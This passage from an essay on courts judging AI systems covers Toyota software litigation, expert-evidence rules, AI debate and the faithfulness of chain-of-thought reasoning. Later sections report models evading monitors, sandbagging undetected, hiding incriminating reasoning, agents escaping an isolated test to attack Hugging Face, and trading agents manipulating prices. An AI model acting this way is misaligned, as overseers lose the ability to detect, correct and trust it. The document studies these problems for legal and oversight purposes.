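Experts for the plaintiffs tested this by deliberately flipping the bit in a running car. In one test, with the cruise control set to 68 miles an hour, Task X stopped running while the car was speeding up. The throttle stayed open, no fail-safe intervened for 30 seconds, and the car passed 90 miles an hour. The tests also suggested that if the driver was already touching the brake when the task stopped, a fail-safe would close the throttle only after she took her foot completely off the brake, which few frightened drivers would do.

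Barr and NASA disagreed about some facts. NASA listed a hardware feature that detects and corrects flipped bits among the system's protections, but Barr said the 2005 Camry's main processor lacked it. NASA also described a watchdog timer, which restarts the computer unless the software keeps resetting it, and wrote that the lowest-priority task reset it. Such a timer detects when the processor is too busy to reach that task. But if Task X dies, the processor has more time for the remaining tasks, so the timer may not detect the failure. Barr criticized the watchdog for failing to detect the death of most tasks.

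The plaintiffs' other software expert, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, criticized the design as a whole. He told the jury that the program had more than 10,000 global variables, which are values that many parts of a program can change, and that good practice is to have almost none. If one is wrong, it is hard to tell which part of the program changed it.

### Bookout v. Toyota

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma in her 2005 Camry when, by her account, it would not slow down. The car left about 150 feet of skid marks, crossed the road at the bottom of the ramp and hit an embankment. Bookout was badly injured and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Bookout and the Schwarz family sued Toyota. The 2005 Camry was not part of the floor-mat and pedal recalls, so the trial was mainly about whether a software fault had caused the crash or Bookout had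 pressed the wrong pedal.

Bookout's lawyers said she had made the skid marks by pulling the parking brake. That is good evidence that she was trying to stop, but it doesn't rule out her having pressed the wrong pedal. A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake is also trying to stop, and may well reach for the parking brake when the car speeds up. The crash recorder in the 2005 Camry kept no data from before an impact, so it could not show whether she had made that mistake.

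The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013) records Koopman's testimony on October 11. Barr testified three days later. He had found no trace of task death in Bookout's car, since restarting the computer would have erased it, but he thought a software malfunction was more likely than not. Toyota replied that nobody had found a fault that caused this crash or any other.

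On October 24 the jury found against Toyota and awarded $1.5 million to Bookout and $1.5 million to the Schwarz family. It also found that the company had acted with reckless disregard for others, so the jurors were due to consider punitive damages next. Toyota settled for an undisclosed sum before they could, so no appeals court reviewed the evidence. The jury gave no reasons for its verdict. Two weeks earlier, a jury in Los Angeles had cleared Toyota over the death of another Camry driver, Noriko Uno. The plaintiffs' lawyers in that case had mainly blamed the lack of a brake override, which closes the throttle when the driver brakes.

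### A claim without an identified bug

Ida St. John was 83 when her 2005 Camry crashed in Columbus, Georgia, in April 2009. She later died, and her grandson continued the suit without claiming that the accident had killed her. According to Claims Journal (2013), the suit was to be the first tried among the injury and death cases that the federal courts had gathered before Judge James Selna of California. Toyota asked him to end the case because her experts had not identified the defect that caused the crash.

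Judge Selna ruled on October 7, 2013, during the Bookout trial, that a jury could consider whether the design of St. John's car was defective and whether Toyota should have warned owners. According to midpage's summary of the ruling, *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing*, Georgia law does not require a plaintiff to name one precise defect if the evidence shows a malfunction and the product cannot record its own failures. St. John had testified that the car accelerated when she took her foot off the brake, and experts had criticized the software. Together, this evidence was enough. The reasoning is close to res ipsa loquitur, except that the court had detailed evidence about what could have gone wrong inside the car.

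Judge Selna threw out the most specific theory, in which an expert described a "full-throttle bug" that could have been tested but wasn't. Earlier in the year he had also rejected a report that claimed to identify a particular bug, because it arrived four months after the deadline. OC Weekly reports that he called it "an entirely new defect at this late date".

Each of these rulings is sensible, but together they may give plaintiffs' lawyers a reason to prefer vague claims. An expert who names a bug has to prove it with a test, while one who says that the software could have failed in several ways may testify without showing that any of those failures happened.

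Georgia law gave the jury another question that it could answer more reliably. Under that law, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and jurors may compare it with a safer alternative. St. John's experts proposed a brake override. NASA had noted that an override protects against unwanted engine power from electronic, mechanical or software causes. A juror can compare the cost of an override with the danger without understanding how the rest of the system works, as with the tugboat radio in *The T.J. Hooper*. But an override doesn't help a driver who is pressing the wrong pedal, so the plaintiff must still persuade the jury that she braked.

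Another federal court, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, was stricter in *Belville et al v. Ford Motor Company*. Nineteen owners of Ford cars from 17 states claimed that Ford's electronic throttle could not properly detect and limit unintended acceleration. In 2018 the judge excluded three of their experts, including Koopman, and ruled for Ford without a trial. Koopman had helped win a verdict in Oklahoma five years earlier, but that case involved a different design and different claims, and a different judge decided what the jury could hear.

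### Settlements about other things

Toyota did not take St. John's case to trial. After the Bookout verdict, it began negotiating with the other injured drivers and bereaved families and later settled more than 250 of their claims, according to Safety Research & Strategies.

Toyota's two largest payments had little to do with whether software caused crashes. One went to owners who said that the controversy and the alleged defects had reduced the value of their cars. Toyota objected in 2010 that these owners had not identified a defect. At that stage, Judge Selna needed only to decide whether their allegations would create liability if true, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Judge will allow Toyota lawsuit to proceed* (2010). Toyota settled in a deal that Claims Journal valued at about $1.6 billion and OC Weekly at $1.8 billion.

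The other was a criminal penalty of $1.2 billion in March 2014. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation* states that Toyota admitted misleading consumers and NHTSA about safety problems. Toyota also had to accept an independent monitor. Attorney General Eric Holder said the company had concealed the extent of its trouble with sticking pedals and floor mats (Courthouse News, 2014). The penalty is therefore not evidence of a software fault. But it is a reason to be careful with what Toyota told investigators about its electronics, and NASA relied on the company for much of its information.

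Some of the verdicts against Toyota concerned older technology. Koua Fong Lee went to prison after his 1996 Camry hit another car in Minnesota and killed members of the Adams family. He was released when other Toyota drivers reported similar experiences. Safety Research & Strategies' *Unfortunate Chapter Continues* describes the later civil trial, in which his lawyer argued that plastic pulleys in the cruise control had overheated and jammed the accelerator cable. The pulleys were physical parts that the plaintiffs could show jurors. The jury awarded nearly $11 million and put 40 percent of the blame on Lee.

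### What the verdict proves

Some engineers see *Bookout* as a lawsuit that exposed bad engineering regulators had missed, and a good deal of evidence supports this view. Barr's team had more time than NASA, and the plaintiffs were paying it to find faults. The team described a way for the throttle to stay open, of the general kind that NASA had looked for without success, and showed on a real car that the fail-safes did not stop it. The plaintiffs could not have shown any of this without the power to make Toyota disclose its code.

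However, nobody has shown that Task X ever stopped running in a customer's car. The experts started their tests by flipping a bit themselves, so the tests showed what a flipped bit would cause but didn't measure how often bits flip. The jurors also had no comparable 18-month review of another carmaker's software. Experts who examine any large program for that long will find faults, and some of the practices these experts criticized may have been common in the industry.

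In 2014 Robert Ruginis cited Barr's work when he petitioned NHTSA to investigate the Toyota Corolla, after his wife's car had hit a parked vehicle. The crash recorder showed the car speeding up with the accelerator at rest. NHTSA obtained the car, tested it and denied the petition. It noted that the recorder updated the pedal reading only about every half second, and its tests confirmed that a quick press of the accelerator could go unrecorded. Such a press is a plausible explanation, since the brakes worked, but the gap between readings also means that a recording of an untouched pedal may not show that the driver left it alone.

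The verdict is weak evidence that software caused Bookout's crash. Every 2005 Camry with the same engine has much the same program, so testimony about the quality of the code is equally persuasive in every case. If software caused one in 20 of the otherwise unexplained crashes in such cars, juries relying only on Barr's testimony would find against Toyota every time and be wrong in 19 of 20 cases. Juries can tell the cases apart only by using evidence about the particular crash, which in *Bookout* consisted of the driver's account and the marks on the road.

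The verdict can still encourage better engineering if it shows that careful companies are less likely to lose than careless ones. If Toyota had protected the memory properly and kept the fail-safes out of Task X, Barr would have had much less to tell the jury, whichever pedal Bookout pressed. Other carmakers can learn what to fix from his testimony. The incentive would disappear if expert witnesses could make every program sound equally bad.

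### Reading a program and auditing a model

Barr's method depended on features of ordinary software that learned models lack. Programmers divide code into parts that do different jobs, so he could find the part that calculated the throttle position and see what else it did. He could predict from the code what would happen if one bit changed, and others could check his prediction in a car. Jurors could follow his explanation without reading the code.

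A large language model consists of billions of numbers that a training process has adjusted. People can read the program that runs the training, but it doesn't specify how the model will behave, such as when it should refuse a request or ignore an instruction. Researchers can sometimes link patterns inside a model to particular concepts, but they cannot yet trace most decisions from beginning to end. Coding standards don't help either, because nobody knows what would make a set of numbers badly written.

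The court would also lack a clear statement of what the model should have done. A throttle should close when the driver releases the pedal, so if it stays open, something is wrong. But when a company tells an AI agent to negotiate with its suppliers, no document lists the right offer for every situation. An auditor can run the model thousands of times and count bad results, but someone must first decide which results are bad. Even for the Camry, NASA wrote that no reasonable amount of analysis or testing could prove the electronics and software free of errors.

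Part of the Toyota review would also work for AI models. Developers surround a model with ordinary software that gives it permissions, records its actions and can shut it down. An expert can read that code, look for a single failure that would disable several protections at once, and cause that failure deliberately to see what happens. A jury could also ask whether the developer left out a cheap safeguard that, like a brake override, works whatever the cause of the behaviour. Unlike a faulty throttle, however, a model may look for a way around its safeguards, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did when they found a way out of their isolated test.

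## Whether AI experts and AI-assisted courts can close the gap

Barr's team needed about 18 months to review Toyota's code. An AI system could read far more in an afternoon, and might understand decisions by an AI agent that no human expert could follow. A court could use such a system as an expert witness, or to help the judge weigh the evidence. But the judge and jury would have to decide whether to believe a system they understand no better than they understand the agent.

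### How judges screen experts

For much of the twentieth century, American courts admitted a scientific technique if experts in the field generally accepted it, a test from *Frye v. United States* (1923). In *Daubert*, the Bendectin case, the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced this test, so federal judges must now decide whether an expert's method is reliable. FindLaw's *Assisting the Court* lists what they should consider: whether anyone has tested the theory, how often it goes wrong, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and how widely the field accepts it. According to the article, few judges know much about any science. Chief Justice William Rehnquist complained in *Daubert* that the ruling might require judges to become "amateur scientists". When Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), only about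 one in twenty clearly understood what it means to test a theory by trying to prove it false.

Many judges also left weak methods for the jury to assess. According to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, the amendment was meant to stop this. The amended rule also requires judges to exclude an opinion that goes further than the method can support. For example, a forensic examiner should not tell jurors that a technique has a "zero rate of error".

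Part of this test is easier to apply to an AI system than to a human expert. Researchers can give the system 10,000 old cases and count its mistakes, which would be impractical with a surgeon. But they can count mistakes only where they know the right answers. Peer review and general acceptance also take time, and developers may replace a model before it has either.

*Rule 706* lets judges appoint a neutral expert, as Judge Pointer did with the scientists in the breast implant litigation. Under the rule, the parties share the cost in most civil cases, and the judge may tell the jury that the court appointed the expert. Judges rarely use this power. In a 1993 study of the reasons by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, only about a fifth of the judges who responded had ever appointed an expert. Sidak (2013), who has served as a neutral expert, recommends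 the practice in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* because opposing economists can confuse both judge and jury.

A court could not easily appoint an AI system in the same way. The rule, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, allows a court to appoint only "someone who consents to act", and both sides may cross-examine that person. A judge who wanted a neutral AI opinion would probably have to appoint a human expert to run the system and answer for it.

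### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 already requires a human expert who relies on an AI system to show that the system is reliable. The law is less clear when nobody calls an expert. In an article introduced by Solum (2026) in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

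The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee's example was an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice suit to prove that a doctor had missed something. The patient's lawyer would have to meet the same reliability requirements as if a doctor had written the report.

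The committee has since redrafted the rule. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the new version. Anyone offering an AI system's conclusions would have to notify the other side and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced them. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof instead, such as convincing tests and studies that found a low error rate. Under the draft note, judges would consider whether the tests resembled the case at hand, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether someone can reproduce the output.

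The note also covers AI systems whose reasoning nobody can explain. The judge should usually find that such a system's method has not been shown to be reliable, but an expert may overcome this by describing how the developers trained the system and proving that it seldom errs. Judges could therefore admit the system's opinion based on its record. This seems sensible for a system that reads scans, because a biopsy can later reveal whether the patient had cancer. But there may be no later test of whether an AI agent negotiated carelessly with a supplier.

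Some lawyers feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without a human expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor whose suggestions appear to have influenced the committee, replied that "the status quo already allows this" (Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). Others doubted there was a problem yet. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness had searched for cases in which someone offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert, and had found none by January 2026. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. These claims are compatible because the witness searched for generative AI, which does not include AI tools such as facial recognition.

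Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee published the first draft for comment in August 2025, but decided on May 7, 2026, not to publish a new draft until it had heard from technical experts. Later that month, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was more than three years away at the earliest. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that when the experts met the committee in Boston on October 15, they struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

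Ontario is moving faster. Its rules committee has sent the attorney general a proposal that would require parties to disclose the AI system they used, how it was trained and their prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

### AI mistakes in evidence and rulings

In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a maker of satirical videos and a state legislator challenged a Minnesota law against election deepfakes. The state relied on a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration, which he had drafted with help from GPT-4o, cited two articles that do not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. Judge Laura Provinzino refused to consider it or let the state file a corrected one. Hancock stood by his opinions, which may well have been right, but she could no longer trust the document.

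The expert in *Matter of Weber* (2024) used Microsoft's Copilot to check his calculation of what a New York trust had lost by keeping a property in the Bahamas. He could not remember what he had asked it or explain how it worked. Judge Jonathan Schopf then asked Copilot, on three court computers, what $250,000 invested in a certain fund in 2004 would have been worth in 2021. He got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The answers differ by only about 0.3 percent, which would hardly matter in most disputes over damages, but a calculation should give the same result each time, and the expert could not explain why this one didn't. The judge rejected his figures, partly for other reasons, and held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it.

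Experts still run into trouble with AI tools. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026) reports on a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert used ChatGPT to help write his report.

In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew AI-assisted rulings after lawyers noticed errors in them. Neals's opinion contained made-up quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases, and Wingate's order named people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley released that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

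A lawyer can discover that a case doesn't exist by looking it up, but nobody in the courtroom would have caught a mistake that only a specialist would notice. These incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often AI systems make such mistakes.

Some people have chosen to let an AI system decide their dispute. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large private arbitration provider, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that are argued entirely in writing. The association used more than 1,500 earlier construction awards to develop the system, and both sides must agree to use it. The AI summarises each side's arguments, the parties can correct the summary, and the AI then drafts a decision for a human arbitrator to review and issue. The reviewer will usually understand a dispute over an unpaid invoice well enough to notice a bad draft. In a dispute over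 the design of an AI agent, the reviewer might not understand enough to judge the draft and have little choice but to sign it.

### Models compared with judges

Experiments with real judges suggest that an AI system may follow the law more closely than they do. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether a precedent supported the conviction. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the judges upheld the two defendants' convictions at rates 45 percentage points apart. None of the judges mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons.

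Eric Posner and Shivam Saran repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in *Judge AI* (2025). Unlike the 31 judges they compared it with, the model followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic details, much as law students had done. Their later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, used an experiment in which 61 federal judges had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time.

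Being unmoved by a likeable party is an advantage in after-the-fact review, where sympathy for an injured person can encourage hindsight bias. But a judge may sometimes have a good reason to depart from the letter of the law, and an experiment that scores answers by legal correctness counts this as a mistake. Both experiments also gave the models all the relevant facts and asked a question of law, whereas the hard part of a lawsuit over an AI agent is finding out what the agent did and whether it was careless.

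### Letting AI experts argue with each other

Courts already rely on opposing experts to expose each other's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed doing the same with AI systems in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two systems argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge, who picks the winner. The judge doesn't need to know how to answer the question, as long as lies are harder to defend than to expose.

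Suppose a company's purchasing agent paid a fraudulent invoice after 5,000 steps of work. The claimant's AI expert says the agent ignored a warning at step 4,312. The company's AI expert replies that the warning concerned another supplier. The judge can read step 4,312 and see who is right without understanding the other 4,999. If the experts disagree about what the warning meant, they can keep narrowing the dispute until they reach something the judge can check.

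Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from the theory of computation. A judge with limited time can check a single expert's solution to any problem in a class called NP. A sudoku puzzle, for example, is hard to solve but easy to check. The same judge could correctly decide any problem in PSPACE by watching two perfect debaters. PSPACE covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Mathematicians believe it is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved this. The result depends on both debaters playing perfectly and on the judge never misjudging the final step.

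Early tests with people gave mixed results. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that two rounds of written argument did not help readers answer hard questions about a text they had too little time to read. Julian Michael and colleagues published an experiment with longer debates in 2023. Judges answering questions about a story they could not read were right 84 percent of the time after hearing two human debaters, compared with 74 percent after questioning one adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

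Akbir Khan and colleagues then used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read a short story that the judges could not, but a tool checked whether the debaters' quotations appeared in it. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60 to 88 percent, and that of weaker AI judges from 48 to 76 percent. When the researchers made both debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, presumably because a true answer is easier to argue for.

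Those judges could have understood the story if they had been allowed to read it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also helps when the judge can see everything but is less capable than the debaters. Their tasks covered mathematics, programming, science and logic as well as reading. Debate did better than a single adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer on every type of task. Compared with judges answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text the judges couldn't see, and results on the other tasks were mixed.

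A court judging an AI agent can have trouble both finding the relevant evidence and evaluating it. The claimant can't see the agent's logs until the defendant discloses them. Debate should help a judge find the passages that matter, but it is much less certain that it helps a judge who has read the right passage and still can't evaluate it.

Debate may also help people who already have strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge claims about COVID-19. Participants judged about 10 percent more accurately after an AI debate than after advice from a single AI system, although sceptics improved less than the others. Jurors also bring opinions to court, and many will have opinions about AI.

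In 2020, after watching people debate physics problems, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater can avoid being caught. The debater builds a long argument from many plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong. The honest opponent can tell that the conclusion is false but cannot find the faulty step, and so has nothing to show the judge. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed new debate rules and proved that, in theory, an honest debater can win under them without finding the faulty step. The proof assumes that the honest argument does not depend on very small differences in probability, an assumption that may not hold for an expert's opinion about an unusual design choice.

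### When both experts make the same mistake

Opposing experts can expose only the mistakes that at least one of them notices. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If a question has four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the most accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them.

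Suppose a court hears three AI experts, each of whom is wrong in one case in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong in one case in a thousand. But if half of each expert's mistakes come from a blind spot they all share, all three will be wrong in about one case in twenty. The judge will see unanimous experts and have no reason to look further. In the invented malpractice cases described earlier, three companies' models missed the same fault in all fifteen runs.

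An AI system that helps the judge may itself be biased. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after accounting for the quality of the answers. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models could recognise their own writing and tended to prefer it. A claimant should therefore worry if the judge's assistant runs on the same model as the defendant's expert while the claimant's expert runs on another company's model.

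American judges must withdraw from a case if they have a financial interest in a party, and lawyers can find such interests in public disclosures. Nobody publishes how similar two models' mistakes are, and any such measure would change with each new version. A court could at least require everyone to disclose which models they used.

### Stronger advocates and weaker cases

The side with more money can usually hire a better expert, and AI may widen this gap. One commenter on Rule 707 warned of an "uneven playing field between under-resourced litigants and those with unconstrained resources", because parties would need expensive specialists to analyse complex systems. A developer accused of carelessness may also have a more capable model than any it sells, and can run it for as long as it likes.

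Khan and colleagues made both debaters more persuasive, so their result does not show what happens when only one side improves. A rough calculation suggests that a large enough advantage for the dishonest side could make judges less accurate than a coin toss. If judges choose the right answer 88 percent of the time when the debaters are equally skilled, the honest side's odds of winning are about 7 to 1. If a better expert then multiplies the dishonest side's odds by ten, the honest side's odds drop to about 0.7 to 1, and the honest side wins only 42 percent of the time.

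In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Jurors differ from potential donors because they hear the other side and have to follow a judge's instructions. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that a human expert could be as persuasive as an AI system in front of a jury.

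In an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 AI models about 707 political issues. The training and prompting that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and most people cannot check dozens of claims during a conversation. In Khan's experiment, by contrast, a tool checked the quotations and an opponent was ready to object. This suggests that before a jury hears an AI expert's testimony, the other side should get links to the evidence behind each claim and time to check it.

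A court could also give both sides the same model and the same computing budget. That would stop the richer side from buying a more persuasive expert, but both sides' experts would almost certainly make some of the same mistakes. Two different models would be less likely to do so, but one would probably argue more persuasively than the other.

### Who checks the AI expert

Furman's draft note would let a judge rely on validation studies, but someone has to check those studies. In medicine, it often becomes clear over time whether an expert was right, since a tumour either grows or doesn't. Mathematics is even better placed, because a short program can check a proof written in a formal language line by line, even if no human can follow it. Courts can rarely use this method for disputes about carelessness, since few of them can be written as proofs.

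For other questions, researchers can test the AI expert on planted faults, as they could test human reviewers, and check whether it changes its opinion when they tell it that the other side is paying. Developers and vendors may resist such tests. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that many of the best tools are proprietary and that their makers are reluctant to reveal how they work. A judge can exclude the evidence in response, but this hurts the claimant if no other tool can read the logs.

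Another possibility is a chain of AI systems, each checking one slightly more capable than itself. Joshua Engels and colleagues modelled this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), using results from four games in which one system tries to catch or outargue another. They measured ability with the rating system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about ten points out of eleven. Against a system 400 points stronger, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in the debate game, but only 10 percent of the time in a game about finding a hidden flaw planted in computer code. Finding such a flaw is close to what a claimant's expert would have to do in a suit over an AI agent's software.

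The outcome also depends on how capable the AI witness is relative to the agent. A less capable witness has the same difficulty as a human expert, but it can read every log and will not miss a plain breach through fatigue. It can reliably tell whether the agent sent money to an account on a fraud list, but not whether an unfamiliar trading strategy was reckless.

A different model of about the same ability has a better chance of understanding the strategy. But it may share the agent's blind spots, and if a rival company built it, that company has a commercial interest in the verdict. A court would want several such models and a record of how often they disagree on cases with known answers.

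Copies of the agent are useful for reruns but are poor judges of its conduct. When METR used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to review agents, the copies tended to adopt the agents' point of view. A copy that considers a decision reasonable may only be repeating the agent's mistake. If the agent has learned to hide something, a copy serving as a witness could hide it too.

By the time of the trial, the AI witness may be far more capable than the agent. A lawsuit can take five years, as malpractice claims do, and AI models improve a great deal in that time. A newer model might explain in minutes a failure that no one could explain when it happened. The judge would still have to trust that model and guard against hindsight, because a flaw that the new model finds easily may have been impossible to find with the tools of the time. One way to check whether developers could have found the flaw would be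 to preserve the testing tools they had when they released the agent, and have the expert run those tools on it.

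## Which supports of deference remain when the expert is an AI system

Courts can defer to human experts whose decisions they do not understand partly because other checks constrain those experts. When a judge refuses to second-guess a merger, a shareholder can still sue a director who had a stake in it, and shareholders can vote the board out. A surgeon who persuades a jury still answers to her colleagues and a licensing board. These checks rely on features of human experts, such as having a career they do not want to lose. An AI agent lacks most of those features, although the company behind it has many of them.

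| Check | What it relies on | AI agent | Company behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review for conflicts of interest | Interests that leave a record | Weak | Fairly strong |
| Review of stated reasons | Reasons that really drove the decision | Doubtful, and getting weaker | Works for decisions its staff made |
| Comparison with peers | Peers who work independently | Weak | Limited, with so few rivals |
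| Removal by the principal | A principal who notices bad work | Stops harm but does not deter it | Customers can leave, bystanders cannot |
| Reputation and licensing | A lasting identity | Weak | Fairly strong |
| Sanctions | Something to lose | Weak by default | Strong, up to what it can pay |

### Conflicts and peers

A court can find a human expert's conflict of interest in contracts and share registers. It can look there for an AI developer's interests too, such as a commission that the developer of a shopping agent earns from certain sellers. But an agent may also pick up aims in training that nobody gave it and that no contract would reveal. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites research in which AI agents trained to trade shares began driving prices up in order to sell, without being asked to.

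Kolt describes a case in which one company's agents negotiate for both the buyer and the seller. A human agent can act for two principals with opposing interests if both consent, but he thinks getting specific consent from millions of users would be highly impractical, if not impossible. A court could see from the company's records that it ran both agents, but not whether this affected the price.

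Peer comparison requires peers who work separately, which copies of one model do not. Even with suitable peers, the comparison could give developers a bad incentive. American agency law requires agents to take the care that agents normally take in similar circumstances, and requires more of those with special skills. Kolt points out that if courts applied this rule to AI, a specialised medical agent would face a higher standard than a general-purpose agent doing the same job. The richest developers might then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to smaller companies that make them less safe.

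### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

Judges who review a government agency depend on its written reasons. Many AI models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This record is useful to a court only if it shows what actually led to the answer, even if it looks better than the record most human experts leave.

To test whether a model's written reasoning omits something that changed its answer, researchers add a cue to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model would otherwise have answered differently but switches to B without mentioning the professor, its reasoning is incomplete. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues used cues such as a pattern in the position of the right answers. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), these cues consistently influenced the models, but the models' written reasoning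 never mentioned them. Models trained to reason at length do better, but Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that the rate at which even these models disclosed relying on a hint was often below 20 percent, a result that *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also cites.

Another kind of test, used by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, removes steps from a model's reasoning or cuts it short to see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer did not depend on the removed part, and a judge who checked that part would learn little about the decision.

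*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges the planted-cue tests. A model may mention the professor only while double-checking an answer it reached on other grounds, so searching the text for the cue can mislead. The paper also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. Human experts are an imperfect standard too, since none of the federal judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned the defendant's character, although their decisions seemed to depend on it.

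The most important question for a court is whether the record would reveal misconduct. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it acknowledged that the model's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when researchers asked it to commit certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

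Astra also needs to write down less of its reasoning. The newsletter Transformer reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, it solved maths problems without writing any reasoning. These problems would take a human expert about half an hour. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that in one test Astra shortened its reasoning merely because researchers told it that someone was monitoring it. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades such monitoring even better in some tests, according to OpenAI's safety documents, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

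Some experts worry more about later models. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more work before it writes a word. The experts fear that other companies will copy and extend the design until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has called for an industry standard to prevent this.

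Written reasoning is still valuable evidence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, said the work would have been much harder without it. But lawsuits could make it less valuable. If a company has to pay damages because its model wrote down a plan to cut corners, it has a reason to train the model to write something more innocent. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI described an experiment on coding tasks in which it penalised such plans. Most of the misbehaviour continued, and the model learned to hide its intentions. OpenAI advised developers against putting such strong pressure on a model's reasoning. Courts could support that advice by treating such training much like the destruction of evidence.

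Researchers are also trying to compare what a model writes with what it computes. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate activity in the model's layers into words and train a classifier to detect where its written reasoning becomes unfaithful. They report that the method also works on other datasets and model designs. To use it, a claimant would need access to the model's internal activity, and the judge would have to trust the classifier.

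None of this affects the reasons people at the company give. A court can read an engineer's emails about why she released a model, and lawyers can question her under oath.

### Removal, reputation and licences

A client can replace a bad adviser, but has to notice the bad work first. Kolt expects this to be hard with AI agents, which may act too fast and in too many places for people to follow. He cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who point out that it is odd to ask humans to supervise systems designed to outperform them. Other AI systems could monitor the agents, but they may fail in the same ways. Even when monitoring identifies a problem, someone still has to act on it.

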